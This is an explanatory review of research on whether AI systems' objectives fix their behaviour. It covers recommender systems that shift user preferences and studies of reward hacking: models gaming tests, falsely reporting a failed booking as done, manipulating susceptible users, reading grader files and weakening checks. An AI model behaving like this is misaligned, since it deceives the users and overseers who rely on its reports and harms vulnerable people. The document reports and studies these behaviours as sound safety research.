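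Early doubts came from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. The opening post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that existing ones did. It argued that people are hard to change, so a system should gain far less from making them more predictable than from showing them what they already want to click on.

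Another user, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a click-maximising algorithm shows it to them, and they may become more extreme as a by-product. Both accounts predict the same feed and the same radicalised users. To tell them apart, reallyeli suggested letting an algorithm choose between an item that many people would click on and a less clickable one that polarises whoever does click. The algorithm would be expected to pick the polarising item only if Russell's account is right.

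A system has an incentive to change its users if doing so would raise its score. A mathematical model or a simulation can show whether this incentive exists in the world it describes, and whether a given learning algorithm would find it. Only data from real users can show whether deployed systems have acted on it.

### Incentives that some learners miss

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents crashes and so fewer of them appear in its data. They call an incentive to cause a shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. They built experiments that contain this incentive to test which learners act on it.

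In one prediction test, a program predicts two numbers each round, with the objective of minimising its squared error. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, but if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number is certain to be zero in the next round. Suppose each number otherwise has a variance of 1. A program that always predicts zero for both has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2. A program that always predicts zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second has no loss on the first and about 1 + 0.25 on the second, for a total of about 1.25. Predicting above 0.5 increases the error on the second number in the current round, but it removes a larger error on the first number in the next.

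Ordinary gradient descent almost never finds this trick, because it adjusts each prediction to lower the current round's loss, and moving away from zero only adds error in that round. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent copying, learners often ended up predicting above 0.5, because a learner that strays above 0.5 soon has an unusually low loss, so the procedure copies it.

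They found the same pattern in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is

(1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½.

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round and a full point less in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set γ, the weight on later rewards, to zero, so a learner that behaves as they intended should defect. The basic learner defected, but with population-based training many learners cooperated.

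A defender of the sufficiency claim could reply that the objective did change, because comparing learners every few rounds in effect counts rewards over a longer period. This explains part of the result. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer procedure that added up rewards between updates, cooperation appeared only if the updates were more than one round apart. But population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared learners after every round. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a round ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the learners are compared.

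Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, can go wrong in the same way without an outer procedure. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes from rounds that followed cooperation, and most of its experience of defecting comes from rounds that followed defection. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, although it was meant to maximise only immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues got this result only when they started the agent with a false record of a poor reward for defecting, and without that record it always learned to defect.

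The prediction test fits the convergence claim, since the trick lowers the loss and a stronger search finds it. The Q-learning runs are evidence against the claim that the objective is sufficient to determine behaviour. Runs with the same reward, algorithm, environment and artificial start settled into opposite habits, and cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds. A defender of that claim can fairly answer that an agent that cooperates under these rules has failed to optimise.

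Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network picks the top article by predicting clicks, and the user clicks on an article. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic grows. The network can therefore become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict or by narrowing the interests of those who stay.

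Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy and changed the mix of users and their interests faster than ordinary training did. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. To check whether better predictions alone explained the faster change in users, Krueger and colleagues compared networks of equal accuracy. Users changed more under population-based training only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed less below that, which suggests that a network must predict fairly well before it can exploit the incentive.

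As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices something now to make the next step easier, a rival gets the benefit. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news service, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training, and it made learning worse when population-based training wasn't used. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because each copy of the audience develops differently, so a policy that works for one may not work for another.

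### Retraining and steering

Companies commonly retrain their models on fresh data as their users change. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out what this retraining leads to when the model itself causes the change. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

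Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people generate when the model is in use. Retraining repeatedly picks the settings that would have done best on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

An optimiser that repeatedly retrains on the data its current model produces stops at a stable point, where the model is already the best one for that data. A steering optimiser looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ), the data distribution that θ produces, so it takes into account that a different model would produce different data. The two procedures can end with different models even though they use the same loss function.

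Suppose a system predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome always averages 0 but has a variance of 1 − 0.5θ. Higher predictions make people less variable. The average squared error is then

(1 − 0.5θ) + θ².

Retraining sets the prediction to the average of the data, which is 0. It treats the variance as fixed, so it stays at θ = 0 with a loss of 1. Steering minimises the whole expression, which gives θ = 0.25. The variance falls to 0.875 and the error from the wrong prediction adds 0.0625, for a loss of 0.9375. As in Russell's argument, the steering system achieves a lower loss by making people more predictable, even though its prediction is further from the true average.

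But people can also change a good deal without any steering. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with an example they describe as a biased coin. Suppose that fans of a show click on its trailer with probability 0.6 + 0.2*q*, where *q* is the click probability that the system predicts, perhaps because a higher prediction earns the trailer a better position.

| Procedure | Prediction | Actual click probability | Average squared error |
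|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Retrain until stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Steer | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 50% to 70%, then to 74%, and eventually towards 75%, where it is exactly right. By then the fans click more than they did at the start, although retraining involves no search for ways to influence them. Steering deliberately exaggerates the prediction and raises clicks a little further. In this example, the incentive to manipulate is real but explains less of the change than retraining does, which is close to what reallyeli suspected about extreme content.

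Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if the loss function is well-behaved and people react weakly enough to the model. They also show that the distance between this point and the best steering solution is at most proportional to the strength of people's reactions. When reactions are strong, retraining may never settle. For example, it keeps swinging back and forth if everyone does the opposite of what the system predicts. A later survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for several learners that retrain at once and for generative models that train on their own output. The generative models settle if the share of generated material in the new training data is small enough.

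### Simulated manipulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested Russell's idea with simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130°. The simulation uses a model from economics in which users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they like now. Users whose tastes lie near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

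A myopic recommender maximised engagement at the present step, while a long-horizon one used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over time. The long-horizon recommender moved users far from their original tastes and towards similar new ones. The myopic recommender had the same effect to a much smaller degree.

Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen content against users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained two more recommenders on an objective that weighted all three scores equally.

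| Recommender | Engagement (tastes at the time) | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by serving content that users would have valued at roughly nothing by their original tastes. Under the new objective, the same algorithm got about 30% less engagement and kept users close to those tastes. Changing the objective had a large effect, but the effect also depended on the learner, since the long-horizon recommender changed far more than the myopic one.

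*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates how a recommender can harm users by changing whom they interact with. Users in a network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copy successful ones. The recommender suggests new neighbours, and its engagement score is the number of times users swap one neighbour for another. Users want to swap only when a neighbour cheats them, so a recommender can raise its score by introducing them to cheats, at least until everyone cheats. Recommenders that maximised engagement generally led to less cooperation than recommenders that aimed at cooperation, "but not always". Competition between recommenders generally produced better results than an engagement maximiser or no recommender at all.

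### Rewards that the system can influence

If a system can change what people want, an instruction to give them what they want becomes ambiguous. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change, including in response to the system's actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He initially rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If a recommender scores each item by Bob's opinion at the time, as click-based systems roughly do, its total is −100 after one item, 0 after two and 100 after three. Its best policy is therefore to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove that,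 in simple cases with two possible reward functions, if converting the person raises the long-run average reward, conversion is always optimal over a long enough planning horizon.

Keeping a recommender's horizon short can also cause problems, because clickbait, like the shouting match that loses two later evenings of viewing, scores well only over a short horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

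Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. If only the person's final opinion counts, the system is free to change that opinion. They think this resembles the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, and suggest that this could explain why chatbots flatter people.

An objective that counts only a person's initial opinion can also cause harm. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. It can even push someone into a life they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him writing poetry despite his dislike of it.

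The most cautious of the eight allows only policies that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

Swapping one of these objectives for another completely changes the best policy, even though Bob and the content stay the same. Yet a company could describe several of them with the same stated objective, "show users what they want". Whoever writes the code then chooses which one is implemented, and may not notice making that choice.

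### Evidence from real users

In all the simulated recommenders described so far, people change because a programmer wrote a rule that changes them. Krueger and colleagues point out that shifts in their news service happen "by construction". Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had set up their simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real users might respond differently. Such work can show that a learner will change users to make them easier to serve if it can, but not that real people can be changed this way, or that changing them would gain a recommender more than showing them what they like now.

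Publicity can obscure the fact that a study's results come from simulations. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, said the 2022 study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although the study simulated both the recommenders and the users.

Researchers have begun to replace hand-written rules with language models that simulate users. In one test, *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 such agents only action and horror films and periodically asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films. The agents came to rate those two genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of scrolling, and tended to rate very different genres lower. Nobody programmed this drift directly, but the language model may have learned it from what people write about films or psychology, and the paper calls for further validation.

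*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on real platforms capture real behaviour but are short and limited to what the platforms allow, whereas simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, reviewed the evidence for a feedback loop in which what people click on changes what the feed shows, which changes what they think, which changes what they click on. They found some support for each link. For example, automated accounts that watch partisan videos tend to be shown more of them. Facebook raised voter turnout by putting a message at the top of the feed, and it changed the emotions users expressed in their posts by altering what they saw. But the effects are often small, and the studies measure different things, so nobody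 can combine them into evidence for the whole loop. The algorithm directly controls only the link from clicks to recommendations, while experiments that randomly change real feeds mostly test how what people see affects what they think.

Russell's mechanism needs a system that can benefit from a later change in the user, so it also matters how far ahead real recommenders look. Some large companies have moved towards longer horizons. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's use of reinforcement learning for recommendations at the scale of billions of users. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender that Spotify built to optimise listening over weeks or months, but it also describes short-term proxies as the pervasive practice in the industry.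 A long horizon makes the incentive to change users available to the learner, but does not show that the learner has found it.

A company could select for long-term effects on users even if each version of its feed optimises only for the next click. Testing many versions and keeping whichever holds users longest works much like population-based training. Ordinary A/B tests, which give a new version to a small random group of users, would detect only some of these effects. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that the old version still serves most people during a test, so it continues to shape what is popular, what creators make and what data future models learn from. The test can therefore misjudge what the new version would do once everyone had it.

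Recent experiments on real users come closer to showing whether recommendations change what people like, but they don't settle it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as unscripted shows or films, in place of others. This design can measure how much recommendations change what people watch while they are on the screen, but a person may watch more films because the home page is full of them without coming to like films more.

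In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a large short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made randomly chosen users more likely to see short videos of celebrities telling them to get some sleep. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their total use rose by 2.18%. Their use remained higher for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

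Luo and colleagues attribute this to a demand that already existed but that the recommender had not detected. It had rarely shown celebrity content to some users, so it had little evidence that they would enjoy it, and ordinary use never produced enough to change its estimate. The campaign forced it to show them this content. Users responded, and the recommender learned from their responses and kept showing them related content afterwards.

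On this reading, a week of unusual data changed the feed for weeks, although the platform's ranking objective stayed the same apart from the temporary boost. This counts against the claim that the objective is sufficient to determine what a real platform does. The campaign also had the opposite effect on people from the one its designers wanted. The result doesn't support Russell's mechanism, because the recommender learned its users' tastes and did not need to alter them.

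Several patterns in the platform's logs support this explanation, including changes in the mix of content users saw and differences between users who had previously seen more or less celebrity content. But the logs only record what people watched, so a taste the campaign uncovered can look much like one it created. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure what people think independently of what they click on, for instance with surveys, as Stray and colleagues propose.

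## Tests in which AI systems exploit their scoring rules

In a test, the experimenter knows both the scoring rule and the task it is meant to measure. This makes it easier to tell whether a high score came from doing the task than it would be from a platform's logs. Researchers found the earliest cases by accident, but they now build tests to measure how often systems game their scores and what changes that rate.

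### A boat and a claw

In a virtual boat race, a program earned points for collecting power-ups. It learned to drive in circles, picking them up over and over, and never completed the race. Engineers also tried to train a digital claw to grab a ball, with a human observer judging its attempts. The claw learned to fool the observer by hovering in front of the ball. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells both cases from a collection that DeepMind researchers published in 2020.

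The boat's behaviour followed directly from its score. Suppose a lap takes 60 seconds and passes ten power-ups, while a tight circle takes 10 seconds and passes three that reappear each time. Circling then collects 18 power-ups a minute and racing collects 10, so a program that maximises points won't finish the race unless finishing earns a large bonus. With the claw, a convincing imitation of a grasp would have earned the same approval as a real one, and training presumably produced the imitation because it was easier to find.

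These cases prove that gaming happens. They can't show how common it is, because people collected them for being striking.

### Optimising against a learned judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a chatbot is trained too far towards a high score on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human opinions would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

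They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which keeps the top-scoring of *n* answers. With either method, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The gold score R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

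where α governs the early gains and β the later losses. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.75, the best of 150 gives 1, and the best of 22,000 gives 0.75 again. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then held up in a test that went to 60,000. They calculated *d* for best-of-n from a standard formula, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) has since shown to be an upper bound, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller.

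Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. This explanation fits the finding that larger proxies had smaller values of β, but the team did not test it directly. Independent, bell-curve errors like those in the benign version of Goodhart's law can't explain the fall, because higher proxy scores would still mean better answers on average.

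*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve, since a proxy that overrates every answer equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

These experiments support the convergence claim, since more optimisation brought more of whatever the proxy overrated. The size of the language model made little difference to the gaming. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points. But the search method did matter, so two systems could score equally well on the same implemented objective and differ in true quality. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first gave worse answers than best-of-n, though it later reached a higher peak gold score.

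The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Retraining the proxy on fresh data should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into *k* rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd log *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. In a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator often develop the same blind spots when each keeps adapting to the other.

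*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues later gave the rule that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

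*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found that reward models with better predictions can give worse results under optimisation. This corrects a natural reading of the original work by Gao and colleagues, who had found weak evidence that two reward models with equally good predictions on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation. Raychev and colleagues' gold model learned to judge short stories from votes on Reddit. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which gave a verdict at once while others wrote out their reasoning first.

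At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the quick judges did. Yet the story-writing models trained with the quick judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. On an Elo scale, which rates contestants by their wins and losses, one model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a model whose judge had received no special training was at 542.

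Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. A limited check with a different learned judge was inconclusive. Still, the result shows that a proxy's accuracy on a fixed set of examples does not determine what happens when the proxy is used as an objective. The outcome also depends on which answers the proxy gets wrong and whether optimisation leads to them.

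### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A chatbot company can also train directly on its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this using language models in place of real users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot that had already been through safety training. In each round they had it talk with the simulated users, then trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

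In one set of conversations, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing, and it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices that users were considering, and to agree strongly with extreme political views.

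In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The rest seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and gave the others appropriate answers. It also targeted the susceptible users when their background details did not describe them as gullible.

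Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible and give a thumbs up only to answers that encourage their worst impulses, while the other 980 give one only to sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 thumbs up, encouraging everyone's worst impulses earns 20, and giving each group the answers it likes earns all 1,000. Targeting is therefore the best policy under this objective, and training found it even though so few users were susceptible.

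The safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the false reports, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests did not detect the problem.

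The experiment is good evidence that an objective can override a model's earlier training. Harmful behaviour also increased sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But the same "maximise thumbs up" objective led to good advice for some users and harmful advice for others, depending on how each group rated the advice.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real people might react in these ways. They also cite a separate study in which chatbots trained on human ratings misled real people in lower-stakes tasks. The training conversations lasted only one or two turns, so this manipulation did not require the long planning horizon that mattered so much in the simulated recommenders.

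### Gaming by released models

Recent tests mostly study released models without training them further. The prompt describes a task and often how a program will score it. The experimenters then count how often the model uses an unintended method to get a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings for such tests in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*.

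| Setting | Task | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then give each one a link for rating the service | Withholding the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Summarise several articles, one of which is missing | Inventing a summary of the missing article |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than a comparable email |
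| Sales | Record the day's valid sales, which fall short of a quota | Recording invalid sales to reach the quota |
| Easy coding | Solve a problem that comes with one faulty test | Passing every test, including the faulty one |
| Hard coding | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, known score | Answer a question | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
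| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between two actions | Choosing the misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

Every leading model tested exploited the scoring rules at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so most often on average, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. This pattern across rival companies' models suggests that a flawed score encourages similar behaviour in very different systems. But the models' rates differed, so the score alone doesn't determine how a model responds to it.

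The amount of reinforcement learning a model has had explains some of the difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, rewarding it for solving problems that a program can check. The second model gamed its scoring rules more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

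Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit them. The cause of the rest is unclear. Training may have rewarded similar exploits or taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Other researchers have designed experiments to test whether such models seek reward.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more at the high level than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. Each model had at least one setting in which longer reasoning reduced gaming.

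Prompts could reduce gaming but not eliminate it. Telling models to skip an impossible task cut gaming in the data entry setting to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others, but it worked less well for coding. Forbidding the specific exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but also had less effect on coding. In real use, a developer would rarely know every exploit to forbid.

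### Equal success by different means

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each model worked on a sealed-off computer with the same tools and instructions. A program outside that computer checked the results, and a second check searched the record of the model's actions for exploits, such as reading files meant for the grader or altering the code that measured performance. A run could therefore produce correct results and still contain an exploit.

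| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 often used exploits and Opus did not. The samples were small, so the true exploit rate for Opus could be a little above 1%, which is still far below the rate for o3. Both systems had the same tasks, tools and scoring rule, so the difference counts against the idea that a scoring rule fixes the behaviour of every system it is applied to.

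A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that developers trained these models on objectives other than the benchmark's score, and that those objectives may account for the differences. The two DeepSeek models fit this reply, since they share an architecture and initial training on text, and DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. But the later training differed in more than the objective, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the objective.

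Thaman's comparisons of a single model under different conditions avoid this problem because the model's training doesn't change. All 13 models gamed the scoring more on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities for exploits but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. Exploits also became much more common when tasks came in chains of at least five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the model can't check for itself.

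Tighter security cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Some of the changes made the grading stricter and so altered the implemented objective. But restricting which files a model could read reduced exploits by 37% on its own, without changing the grading or the objective it implemented.

Even a zero rate of gaming on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a system will behave on the next. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both explicitly gamed the tests. Rogero cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of another coding test in about 80% of its attempts.

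Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a 2017 set of small grid puzzles into text for language models. The models can see one reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. One puzzle is a simpler version of the boat race. Its visible reward comes from crossing arrows in the right direction, and its hidden reward measures progress around the track.

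Without special training, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, earning 24 points of visible reward and 48 of hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward alone. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions learned to step back and forth, and ended with about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones.

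The lap-driver and the trained models therefore scored nearly the same on the same objective, but only the lap-driver did what the designers wanted. A defender can object that neither had finished optimising, since Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible visible score at around 50. But that estimate is rough and comes from the original puzzles, which had a different step limit.

The smaller models never learned to drive laps because they never tried it. They found the quick reward at once, and training reinforced the behaviour that earned it. In another puzzle with a tempting shortcut, the same thing happened even when Çağatan and Zhao prompted the model to explore, let it see more of its own past moves or gave it credit for individual steps.

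Good behaviour can also be accidental. One puzzle tests whether a model avoids a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score on this puzzle, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

### The same task under different instructions

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether telling a model plainly what its users want stops it from exploiting its scoring rules, as it should if the stated objective governs behaviour. METR gave one task with five different instructions. Rogero reproduces the results.

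| Instruction | Attempts with gaming |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping the gaming. The differences between them may mean little. With 20 attempts per instruction, for example, the gap between 80% and 95% would be only three attempts. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes an independent rerun of one METR task, in which o3 made ten attempts to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. A second model, acting as judge, flagged all ten as gaming.

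These results look very different from those in the sales setting, where forbidding the exploit nearly eliminated it. One likely reason is that the sales instruction named the exact behaviour to avoid, while "do not cheat" does not specify what counts as cheating. The models and tasks also differed. In the boat race puzzle, telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told the goal.

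In all these cases, the experimenters changed the stated objective but not the scoring code. The effect on behaviour ranged from almost none to almost complete, so neither the stated objective nor the scoring code explains the behaviour by itself. Developers can also change the instructions during training, as in inoculation prompting, which tells the model that it is allowed to game the scoring.

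### Whether more capable models game more

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models game their tests more. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, also found more gaming in more capable models, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses long coding projects, found less gaming in more capable models. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gamed METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

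The design of the tests may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, but it can also solve more problems honestly. On *ImpossibleBench*, only finding exploits can raise the score. Where honest solutions exist, greater ability may reduce gaming, which would fit Thaman's finding that exploits become more common as honest work gets harder. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Cursor's review of a benchmark built from real software problems, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from looking up a known answer.

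Companies also change their training between model generations, so comparing old and new models does not isolate the effect of capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and solved slightly more of Thaman's tasks, but its exploit rate was 0%, compared with 3.9% for the older model.

Rogero finds clearer evidence that exploits become more sophisticated as models improve, with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as the extreme case. A simple count of exploits doesn't show this change, because an invented summary and an attack on another company's computers each count as one.

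Gaming also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for false reports of success and attempts to weaken checks on the model's work. It found high rates of both and judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe cases.

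## Training experiments that keep the objective and change something else

Comparisons between released models rarely isolate a single cause. Researchers who train their own models can keep the reward or loss the same and change one other thing, such as the training levels or the wording of a prompt.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

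This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Unlike the boat that circled for power-ups, the CoinRun agents scored badly in the new levels because they kept running right when the points were elsewhere.

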